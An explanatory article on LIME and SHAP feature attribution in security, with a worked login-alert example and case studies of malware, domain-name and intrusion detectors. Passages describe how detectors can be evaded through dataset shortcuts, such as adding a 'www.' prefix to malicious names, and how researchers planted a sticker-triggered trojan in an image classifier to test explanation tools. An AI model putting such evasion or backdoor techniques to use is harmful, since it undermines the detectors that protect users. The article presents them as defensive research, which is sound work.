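# LIME and SHAP in security and safety engineering: what feature importance scores show and why experts must interpret them

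## How LIME and SHAP score the inputs to a prediction

LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction by a machine-learning model, such as a malware detector's verdict on a file, by giving each input a number meant to show how much it contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which applies a 1953 result from game theory about dividing a team's winnings among its members. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025, *Which LIME should I trust?*).

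Security teams want explanations because they increasingly rely on neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which perform far too many operations for anyone to follow. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explanation methods in security, describes two kinds of user. A developer wants to check that a malware classifier relies on relevant properties of the file, while an analyst wants grounds for believing or dismissing an alert. One example in the survey is an alert for a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open entry points. If the explanation attributes the alert to many short connections with few successful logins, the analyst has some reason to trust it, because port scans look like that.

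A *feature* is one input to a model, such as a sensor reading, a requested permission, or a count of failed logins. *Feature attribution* assigns each feature an *importance score*, a number that represents its contribution to one prediction.

A small made-up alert model keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. It scores logins by this rule:

score = 0.1 + 0.2F + 0.1T + 0.4FN

F is 1 if many failed logins came just before this one, T is 1 if the login happens at night, and N is 1 if it comes from a country new to that user. Each is 0 otherwise. For a login with all three, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8.

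The last term is harder to score because it depends on two inputs. A new country adds nothing by itself, but it adds 0.4 when failed logins accompany it. Even someone who can read the full rule cannot tell from it how much of that 0.4 belongs to the country and how much to the failed logins. Night time is not part of any such combination, so LIME and SHAP both give it 0.1. Their scores differ only in how they divide the joint term.

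### One prediction or many

Both methods are *local*, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficient is a global explanation because it applies to every input. Multiplying it by the feature's value in one case gives a local explanation.

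In more complicated models, a feature's importance to one prediction can differ from its importance across all predictions. Suppose the alert model scores a second login, made by day from the user's home country after many failed attempts. The score is 0.3, and the country contributes nothing to it. Averaging over the two logins would give the country a moderate importance that fits neither alert. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter globally but not to a given prediction, or the reverse.

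People still want an overall view of a model before they deploy it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a small set of predictions that represent the model's behaviour without repeating one another, and shows the user an explanation of each. SHAP users more often pool the scores from many predictions and plot them together. An analyst examining one alert needs the local explanation, and a chart of the features that matter most on average is a poor substitute for it.

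### LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME treats the complex model as a black box that returns a score for any input. It varies the input, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

1. **Perturb the input.** LIME first describes the input in terms that a person can read, such as words in a message or patches in an image. It then creates variants in which some of these are on and others off. For text, "off" usually means deleting the word. For an image, it means greying out the patch. For a table of numbers, it means putting another value in place of the original.
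2. **Query the model.** LIME runs each variant through the complex model and records the score.
3. **Weight the samples by closeness.** Variants that resemble the original input count for more than variants that differ from it in many places.
4. **Fit a linear model.** LIME finds the linear formula that best reproduces the recorded scores, given those weights. The coefficients of that formula are the importance scores.

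Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model, x is the input, and g is a candidate from the family G of simple models. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x, and πₓ defines what "near" means. Ω is a penalty for complexity, so the formula asks for the simple model that best trades accuracy against readability. In the version that most people use, g is linear and L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

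L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a perturbed input, z′ is its list of on/off switches, D is a distance, and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from x. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short by limiting it to at most K non-zero coefficients. The running time depends mostly on how fast the complex model makes predictions. In 2016, explaining a prediction by 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by an image network took around ten minutes.

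With only three features there is no need to sample, since there are just eight on/off combinations. Let "off" mean 0, and choose the kernel width so that each removed feature cuts a sample's weight to a quarter (with D² counting the removed features, this means σ² of about 0.72). The fit then comes out like this:

| Features left on | Weight | Alert score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, T, N | 1 | 0.8 | 0.784 |
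| F, N | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.684 |
| F, T | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.464 |
| T, N | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.264 |
| F | 1/16 | 0.3 | 0.364 |
| N | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.164 |
| T | 1/16 | 0.2 | −0.056 |
| none | 1/64 | 0.1 | −0.156 |

The fitted formula is −0.156 + 0.52F + 0.1T + 0.32N, so LIME's importance scores are 0.52 for failed logins, 0.32 for the new country and 0.1 for night time.

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) sets out a theorem that can be used to check these figures by hand. Cutting the weight to a quarter for each removal is equivalent to leaving each feature on with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Turning F on always adds 0.2, and it adds another 0.4 when N is also on, which happens 80% of the time. That gives 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. Turning N on adds 0.4 when F is on, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

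The table also shows where the approximation holds. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. It is good near the login in question, where the formula gives 0.784 and the true score is 0.8, but poor far away, where the formula gives a negative score to a login with no warning signs. LIME's design allows this. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the error on the samples and showing it to the user, because a model's output may curve so sharply around an input that no linear formula fits well even there.

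LIME's user can choose the kernel width, and the scores depend on it. With a very wide kernel, all eight combinations count equally, and the scores become 0.4 for F and 0.2 for N. With a very narrow one, only the removal of a single feature counts, and the scores become 0.6 and 0.4. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) show that the wide extreme gives Banzhaf values, another way of dividing credit from game theory, and the narrow extreme gives leave-one-out, which records how far the score drops when one feature is removed. They found that the default width for text in LIME's popular software is close to the wide extreme. For tables of numbers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that changing the width can even flip the sign of a coefficient, so that a feature that seemed to raise the score now seems to lower it.

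### Shapley values: averaging over every order

SHAP instead starts with a login in which every feature is absent, then adds the features one at a time and records how much each raises the score. These amounts depend on the order in which the features are added. If the failed logins come first, they add 0.2 and the new country then adds 0.4. If the new country comes first, it adds nothing and the failed logins then add 0.6.

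The *Shapley value* removes this dependence by averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Three features can be added in six orders. If absent features are set to 0, F adds 0.2 in the three orders where it comes before N and 0.6 in the three where it comes after, so its average is 0.4. N adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before F and 0.4 in the other three, for an average of 0.2. T adds 0.1 in all six.

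The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the *marginal contribution*, which is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. For failed logins, the four possible sets are the empty set, T alone, N alone, and T and N together, with shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The marginal contributions are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the weighted sum is again 0.4.

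One consequence makes these scores attractive for reports. They always add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference value, meaning the score when every feature is absent:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − φ₀

The login's feature scores add up to 0.7 (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1), which is the prediction of 0.8 minus the reference value of 0.1. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy* and add two other requirements. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features do, that feature's score must not fall. They prove that among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

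LIME fails this test with its usual settings. Its scores for the login add up to 0.94, well above 0.7, because its objective doesn't require the total to match. This is a defect for a user who wants to break a score down into parts that add up to it, but it may not matter to one who wants to know how the score would respond to small changes.

The proof establishes a unique set of scores only for a given definition of v(S), the model's score with some features absent. There are several reasonable ways to define v(S).

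### Reference data: what "absent" means

Most models cannot run with an input missing. The alert model needs some value for N, so a method that treats the country as absent has to substitute another value. These substitute values are the *reference data*, also called the background data or the baseline.

So far the stand-in has been 0 for every feature, so we have been comparing the login with a quiet daytime one from home. Now suppose the alert is for a travelling salesman whose every login comes from a new country. A sensible reference for him has N = 1, with F and T at 0. The reference score is still 0.1 and the prediction is still 0.8, so the gap to explain is still 0.7. But replacing the country now changes nothing, because it is the same in the reference and the login. Failed logins add 0.6 in every order, and the Shapley values become 0.6 for F, 0 for N and 0.1 for T.

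The model and the login have not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, demonstrate the same effect with a model that multiplies two inputs and conclude that each answer is valid relative to its own reference.

SHAP software usually takes a collection of reference rows and averages over them. As Chen and colleagues explain, the result equals the average of the Shapley values that each row would give separately. Ten daytime reference users with no failed logins, nine at home and one abroad, would give F a score of 0.42 and N a score of 0.18. An engineer who uses a different sample of users will get different scores. More computing would not remove the difference because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out, changing the background data changes the quantity that the software is estimating.

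The choice of reference values can change the scores a lot, even for a simple model. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) takes a model that adds up four inputs and explains its output for the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a reference of zeros, the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10, all four scores are negative, because the reference rows add up to about 20 on average and the actual total is 10. Both sets of scores are arithmetically correct, but the second would puzzle a reader who did not know about the reference rows.

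Tables of data probably have no neutral reference point that would avoid the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such data rarely has one and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. Zero is an especially risky default because its meaning may depend on how someone happened to code the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a feature for sex. A man's sex gets an importance score of zero if the data codes men as 0, but an equivalent model gives the same man a score of −10 if the data codes men as 1.

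A better approach is to choose the reference to suit the question. A doctor might need to compare an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men or with that of the whole population, depending on the question. For a login alert, the natural references are the user's own history, the user's department and the whole company.

Another choice is whether the stand-in values should depend on the features that remain present, which matters when features are correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results, and they argue that this makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the uniqueness proof as a reason to trust a particular set of scores, but it applies less to a user who states the reference data and reads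 the scores as a comparison with it.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula requires the model's score for every possible set of features. Three features form eight sets, but 20 form more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. SHAP is therefore a family of algorithms that calculate or approximate the Shapley values with less computation. Engineers most often encounter KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

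KernelSHAP works with any model, and it is closely related to LIME. It also turns features on and off, queries the model and fits a linear formula by weighted least squares. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the complexity penalty is zero and a sample with s of the M features present has this weight:

weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or none are, which forces the formula to match the model exactly in both cases. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the model's outputs in those two cases. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features go missing, while KernelSHAP gives the most weight to samples with nearly all features present or nearly all absent. With ten features, a sample with one feature present gets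 70 times the weight of a sample with five.

In the login example, with zeros as the reference, the six mixed combinations all get a weight of 1/3. Requiring the three scores to add up to 0.7 simplifies the fitting problem. The score for F must be as close as possible to both 0.2, F's contribution when it is added first, and 0.6, its contribution when it is added last, so the score is the midpoint, 0.4. In the same way, the score for N is 0.2, halfway between 0 and 0.4. These are the same Shapley values as before.

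When there are many features, KernelSHAP can only try a sample of the combinations, so its scores are estimates that vary somewhat from run to run. It usually fills in absent features with values from the reference rows, regardless of the values of the features that are present.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which applies only to decision trees and collections of them. These models are common in fraud and intrusion detection. A decision tree sends each input down a series of yes/no branches to a final score, and TreeSHAP uses this structure to avoid trying every combination of features. As it moves down the tree, it tracks what proportion of all feature sets would reach each endpoint. For a collection of trees, TreeSHAP adds up each feature's scores from the individual trees. This works because a feature's Shapley value for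 a sum of trees is the sum of its Shapley values for each tree.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the running time of the direct method as proportional to TLM2^M, for T trees with at most L endpoints each and M features. TreeSHAP reduces this to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. With 30 features and trees six levels deep, the factor multiplying TL falls from about 32 billion to 36.

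The two versions of TreeSHAP treat absent features differently. *Interventional* TreeSHAP fills them in from reference rows that the user supplies, and it computes the resulting Shapley values exactly. *Path-dependent* TreeSHAP needs no reference rows. When it reaches a branch that depends on an absent feature, it follows both sides and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Suppose the alert model is a tree that splits first on failed logins (F), and 10% of the training logins had them. For a night login from a new country with F absent, the path-dependent version would mix a score of 0.8 (weight 10%) with a score of 0.2 (weight 90%) to get 0.26. The interventional version with a zero reference would give 0.2. If a report says only "used SHAP", readers can't tell which comparison the engineers made.

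### Methods that use gradients

LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's answers. With access to a neural network's internal parameters, other methods become available, and Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compare several of these with LIME and SHAP on security tasks. Three of them come up repeatedly in the security literature:

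- **Saliency maps** score each feature by the gradient, that is, by how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly.
- **Integrated gradients** add up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, and multiply by how far each feature moved.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and keeps the total constant on the way.

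If F, T and N could take values between 0 and 1, a saliency map would score them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 for the login. Integrated gradients from a zero reference would score them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods do not always agree.

### Three correct answers about one login

The same alert from the same model now has three explanations:

| Method | Failed logins (F) | Night time (T) | New country (N) | Total |
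|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all-zero reference | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shapley values, reference user always in a new country | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| LIME, each removal cutting the weight to a quarter | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The three scores for the new country (0.2, 0 and 0.32) are all correct, and they differ because each method measures something different. An analyst who saw only the numbers might conclude that at least two of the methods were broken.

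With the all-zero reference, SHAP divides up the 0.7 difference in score between this login and one with no warning signs. Failed logins and the new country produce 0.4 of that difference only in combination, so the Shapley value splits the 0.4 evenly between them. With the travelling user as the reference, SHAP explains why this login scores higher than that user's ordinary ones. The country gets no credit because it is not unusual for him. LIME finds the linear formula that best tracks the alert score as features are removed from this login, giving the most weight to small changes. Most of the samples that carry weight still contain both features, so each gets credit for most of the joint 0.4. Part of the 0.4 is therefore counted twice, which makes the total too high.

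Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both used the same reference and perturbed the input in the same way. On real models, sampling error and poor fits add to these differences of definition, and people who apply LIME and SHAP to the same decision often get conflicting explanations. It helps to check whether the explanations describe the same comparison before asking which one is right.

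### What the model used, what caused the event, what to do

Even a perfectly computed score shows only how a model's output depends on its inputs, but this is useful in itself. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in those about atheism. The fault was not visible in the accuracy figure, but anyone who knew what the messages were about could see it in LIME's explanation.

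Importance scores do not identify what caused an event. For example, two logins might both score 0.8. In one, a criminal abroad is trying stolen passwords from a list at night. In the other, an employee has just landed in a country she has never visited and keeps mistyping her password. The three inputs are identical, so the model gives both logins the same output, and any given method with the same settings gives them the same importance scores. No refinement of LIME or SHAP could distinguish the two logins, because the model never received the information that separates them.

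Descriptions of SHAP often use the word "interventional". Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention changes the values fed into the model, not the real-world quantities they represent. The word can mislead because it suggests an experiment on the world. Setting N to 0 lowers the alert score from 0.8 to 0.4. A criminal can lower the score by the same amount by routing the connection through the victim's home country, but the attack remains just as dangerous.

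An importance score of 0.4 for failed logins is not enough to decide whether to lock the account, telephone the user or wait. That decision also depends on what the account can reach, how much harm a false alarm would do, and whether someone can quickly confirm where the user is. In *expert interpretation*, a person who knows the system decides what a score means for it and how to respond. For the login, the analyst might start by checking the travel calendar and the addresses that the failed attempts came from, neither of which is an input to the model.

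## Malware detectors: attributions that exposed flawed training data

In the message classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, the word "Posting" was a *dataset artifact*, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but is unrelated to the real task. A model that relies on one has learned a *shortcut*. Ordinary testing usually fails to reveal shortcuts because developers tend to draw the training and test data from the same collection, so both contain the artifact. A shortcut in a malware detector is also a security hole, because an attacker who discovers it may be able to escape detection by changing a detail that doesn't affect the attack.

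Feature attribution in security is probably most useful for finding artifacts. Much of the evidence comes from Warnecke and colleagues, who rebuilt four neural-network systems from published research and explained their predictions with six methods. They report that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions in all four.

| System | Task | What the network receives | Dataset | Accuracy |
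|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Detect malicious Android apps | Permissions, hardware requirements, suspicious calls, network addresses | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Detect malicious PDF files | 135 features of the document's structure | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Detect malicious Android apps | The app's raw instructions | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | Code snippets cut to 50 tokens (words and symbols) | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

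The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, saliency maps, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LEMNA, a black-box method built for security. For VulDeePecker, each method produced a different list of the ten most important features.

Warnecke and colleagues compared the methods on six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy:** do the top-ranked features really drive the prediction?
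- **Sparsity:** does the explanation single out few enough features for a person to check?
- **Completeness:** does the method give a usable explanation for every input?
- **Stability:** does a repeat run give the same top features?
- **Efficiency:** is the method fast enough for an analyst's normal work?
- **Robustness:** can an attacker manipulate the explanation separately from the prediction?

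### Deleting the top features

Descriptive accuracy is a way to measure fidelity. The tester deletes the k features with the highest importance scores and records the model's remaining confidence in its original answer:

DA_k(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c

Here c is the class that the model first predicted, and x₁ to x_k are the top k features. If the explanation picked the right features, confidence in c drops quickly as k grows. The area under the curve of confidence against k summarises the result, and a smaller area means a better explanation.

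The alert model from the previous section, which gave the suspicious login a score of 0.8, illustrates the test. If an explanation ranks failed logins first, the new country second and night time third, deleting them in that order lowers the score to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. An explanation with the reverse order gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The score falls more slowly, so the second explanation does worse on the test. Because the test depends only on the order of the features, LIME and the zero-reference Shapley values would tie, since they ranked the login's features in the same order.

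For the two systems with tables of features, Warnecke and colleagues deleted a feature by setting it to zero. In DAMD they replaced instructions with one that does nothing, and in VulDeePecker they replaced tokens with zeros. These were the results:

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |
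| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| Saliency maps | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |

LIME did better than SHAP and LEMNA on every system, and SHAP came last on three of the four. The DAMD results are the most worrying, because deleting the instructions that LIME, SHAP or LEMNA ranked highest barely reduced the detector's confidence. Only integrated gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal reduced it substantially.

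SHAP's poor results are consistent with the uniqueness proof for Shapley values. KernelSHAP only estimates those values, and some DAMD apps have more than 500,000 features. The test also measures something slightly different, since it deletes features from the complete input, while a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all orders in which features can be added. All four systems are neural networks, so the results provide no evidence about TreeSHAP. Deletion tests also have a general weakness, because an app with its main features set to zero may not resemble any real app, and some of the drop in confidence could come from how unusual the input is.

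### Why the method built for security did not win

Security researchers introduced LEMNA in 2018 to deal with two limitations of LIME. One is that a single linear formula fits badly where a model's output curves sharply. LEMNA instead fits a weighted mixture of K linear formulas:

f(x) = Σ πⱼ (βⱼ · x + εⱼ), for j = 1 to K

Each βⱼ is the set of coefficients for one formula in the mixture, πⱼ is that formula's weight, and εⱼ is random noise. Warnecke and colleagues used three formulas and 500 perturbed copies of each input. LIME's other limitation is that it scores each feature separately, although an instruction in a program often makes sense only next to its neighbours. LEMNA therefore uses a constraint called *fused lasso*, which pushes adjacent features towards similar scores.

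The constraint seems to have done as much harm as good. It spreads importance across stretches of code, including parts that do not matter. For one sample of GoldDream, a family of Android malware, LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a score above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. LRP gave 14 instructions a score that high, few enough for an analyst to read. On the sparsity measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more scores are near zero, LEMNA got 0.416 for VulDeePecker, compared with 0.745 for LIME and 0.813 for SHAP.

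LEMNA was also slow, taking three minutes per explanation on average and about an hour for the largest app. SHAP averaged 4.8 seconds and LIME 0.2 seconds. LEMNA's more flexible formula did not solve the underlying problem that it still has to infer the network's behaviour from random changes to the input.

### Files that the black-box methods could not explain

Random changes to an app are informative only if some of them change the detector's verdict. Warnecke and colleagues found that an explanation could sometimes succeed when just 5% of the perturbed copies switched class, but about two-thirds of the Drebin+ apps and 45% of the DAMD apps didn't reach even that level. Most of these apps were benign, because the detectors look for a few features that mark an app as malicious. Deleting those features changes a malicious app's verdict to benign, but deleting features from a benign app rarely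 changes its verdict.

For one benign app in the Drebin+ data, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so an analyst could not learn from the scores why the detector had classified the app as benign. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value. The scores may have been zero because the detector also classifies an empty app as benign, which would leave almost no difference to divide among the features.

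The three black-box methods also often changed their top features when run again on the same file. An attacker could in principle manipulate any of the six methods, including those that use the network's parameters, but Warnecke and colleagues note that the known attacks would be hard to carry out on program code because a small change can easily break the program.

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" therefore recommends integrated gradients or LRP for anyone with access to the network's parameters, and LIME for anyone without. An outside auditor can also train a copy of the detector on the original's outputs and explain the copy with LRP. About 70% of the copy's top ten features matched those of the original for Drebin+, and about 55% did for Mimicus+.

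### One buffer overflow, two explanations

A code snippet from the VulDeePecker data gives an example of disagreement. The program reserves space for 50 characters. It then uses the function `wmemset` to fill a separate area with the letter C, and `memmove` to copy 100 characters from there into the space for 50. This is a *buffer overflow*, a common vulnerability in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

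Integrated gradients scored `wmemset` as important evidence of a vulnerability. LIME scored `memmove` as important and `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, because the overflow happens at `memmove`.

An explanation can match an expert's understanding of the bug and still be wrong about the model. Before the snippet reached the network, VulDeePecker had replaced the numbers with placeholders such as INT0 and INT1 and cut off most of the line that reserves the space. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the network therefore had no information about the relationship between the two sizes, so it cannot have used the programmer's reasoning. The deletion test is a better guide, but it is inconclusive here because LIME and integrated gradients scored almost the same on VulDeePecker as a whole (0.571 and 0.574).

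### The artifacts, and what it took to recognise them

None of the methods labels a feature as an artifact. Each produces a ranked list, and someone who knows the field has to notice that an entry does not belong there. These are the clearest cases that Warnecke and colleagues describe:

| System | Features with high scores | What the expert had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicus+ | The number of trailer sections and of US-letter-sized boxes in the PDF | Trailers are an ordinary part of a PDF file, and page size has no bearing on whether the file is dangerous |
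| Drebin+ | A touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet permission, as signs of a benign app | Malicious apps commonly have all three |
| VulDeePecker | Semicolons, brackets and equals signs | Such symbols fill all C code, safe or not |

The DAMD results were more encouraging. Warnecke and colleagues report artifacts in all four tasks, but their DAMD examples show that the detector had learned real signs of malware. In GoldDream samples, the high-scoring instructions belonged to a routine that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores the details to send to an outside server. Drebin+ had also learned some sensible features, such as permission to send text messages, which the FakeInstaller malware family uses to make money by secretly texting premium-rate numbers. Recognising these features as valid took as much knowledge as recognising the artifacts.

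Some features are hard to classify as good or bad. Mimicus+ relied heavily on the amount of JavaScript in a PDF. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the benign ones, and it is reasonable to check for because attackers often use it to run malicious code. But a detector this dependent on it is fragile, because an attacker could disguise the JavaScript or do without it. To recognize this weakness, an expert has to consider what attackers could do next as well as what they have already done.

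LIME and SHAP contributed only partly to these discoveries. Warnecke and colleagues relied mainly on integrated gradients and LRP when they examined the PDF and DAMD data. An analyst using only SHAP would have missed the artifact in the benign Android app, because SHAP returned only zeros for it. A saliency map of the same prediction highlighted the touchscreen, the launcher entry and the internet permission.

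### Confirming a suspected shortcut

A suspicious feature near the top of a list is a reason to investigate. *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) shows one such investigation, of detectors that distinguish domain names generated by malware from ordinary ones. An infected computer tries many generated names until it reaches one that the attacker has registered, and then receives instructions from it. Drichel and Meyer reproduced a published neural network that told generated names from ordinary ones with 99.9% accuracy.

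Drichel and Meyer explained the network's predictions with five methods that use its parameters, including integrated gradients and LRP. They then grouped similar explanations and read through the groups. The dots in domain names often received high scores. Drichel and Meyer suspected that the dots mattered only because the network used them to infer a name's length and its number of parts. The training data supported this suspicion, since benign names had seven dots on average and malicious names had one.

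Another group of explanations highlighted the prefix "www." in benign names. Drichel and Meyer tested the prefix's effect by adding it to 585,907 malicious names that the detector had caught, and the detector then missed 74% of them. Only a few thousand of the roughly one million training names had the prefix, so even a rare artifact in the training data can make a detector much less reliable.

When the researchers removed all names generated by Mirai, a well-known malware family, from the training data, the detector still caught the Mirai names that ended in ".online" or ".tech" but missed every one that ended in ".support". The explanations showed that it caught the ".tech" names by luck, because it was responding to the final letters "ch", which is also the ending for Swiss domains. In the training data, 2,063 malicious names and only 51 benign ones ended in ".ch".

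A name's ending is statistically valid evidence, because endings differ between malicious and benign names, but attackers can choose another ending whenever they like and add any prefix to a domain they control. Knowing how domain registration works, Drichel and Meyer restricted the detector to the central part of the name. Accuracy had already fallen from 99.9% to 96.9% when they removed invalid and repetitive names from the data, and the restriction lowered it to 89.1%. Much of the original accuracy had come from shortcuts and an easy test. False alarms rose from 0.3% of benign names to 10.5%. On a more realistic test, with traffic recorded on another network 17 months later, the restricted detector caught 86% of malicious names with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

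LIME and SHAP helped expose a shortcut in several models described in *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained the models on traffic from a university campus in Santa Barbara to detect attackers who guess passwords by brute force. The models performed perfectly on the campus data but poorly on traffic from cloud servers. The researchers ran LIME and SHAP on 100 randomly chosen samples, and in all 100 the top feature was "time to live" (TTL), a counter in each packet that goes down by one at every router and so partly reflects how far the packet has travelled.

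Beltiukov and colleagues say that this result was necessary but not sufficient to establish a shortcut. The proof came from the campus network, which had a flat layout. Nearly all the computers that produced harmless traffic had the same TTL, and the models had learned to treat any other value as an attack. This explained why most of the models' errors were false alarms. Nobody could have learned this from the importance scores without examining how the network was built.

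The researchers needed two attempts to fix the data. They first collected traffic from a more varied set of computers, but performance barely improved. LIME and SHAP now ranked a different feature highest, the server's initial limit on how much data it could accept. This limit might be loosely related to an attack, since a busy server may accept less, but it should not determine the classification. The researchers then slowed the simulated attack by making it open a new connection for each guess, and they added more varied harmless traffic. The models' F1 scores on cloud traffic, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to between 0.92 and 0.95. Deleting the suspicious feature from the previous dataset was less reliable, with scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.91.

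The team had first spotted the TTL problem with Trustee, a tool designed to condense a whole model into one small decision tree. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), who designed Trustee, argue in *AI/ML for Network Security* that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are of limited use for finding such problems because they explain individual decisions, so the results depend on which decisions someone picks. Any sample would have revealed a shortcut as dominant as the TTL, but one that affects one input in a thousand would be easy to miss.

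Jacobs and colleagues also point out that a single confirmed shortcut proves that a model is flawed, but finding none does not prove that it is sound. For example, after the second round of fixes to the password-guessing models, Trustee, LIME and SHAP showed no obvious shortcuts. Yet the average F1 score dropped to about 0.85 when the attacker switched to a different password-guessing program.

### Faults planted in advance

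These case studies report the faults researchers found, and there is no way to count the faults they missed. A fairer test is to plant a fault on purpose and see whether an explanation reveals it. Researchers ran the main tests of this kind on image classifiers between 2022 and 2024.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted *trojans* in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. In one example, they added a smiley-face sticker to a small fraction of the training images and changed the labels of those images. The classifier then answered "bullfrog" 96% of the time when the sticker appeared anywhere in a picture.

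Casper and colleagues then gave 16 attribution tools pictures that contained a sticker and checked how closely each tool's map of important pixels matched the sticker's location. They compared the tools with a simple edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the classifier. Few tools clearly beat the edge detector, and only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the prediction changes, did so consistently. LIME and a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling beat it modestly on average. Casper and colleagues do not list KernelSHAP or GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, among the tools that beat it.

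This is a poor result, especially since the tools received pictures that already contained the trigger, and planted rules tend to be stronger than the faults models pick up by accident. But the test was also harsh, because it compared the maps with the sticker pixel by pixel. A map that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would have scored badly even though a person might have found it helpful. A picture also has about 50,000 pixels that mean nothing individually, whereas Mimicus+ has 135 named features. The results are therefore a strong warning about images but a weaker one about tables of security data.

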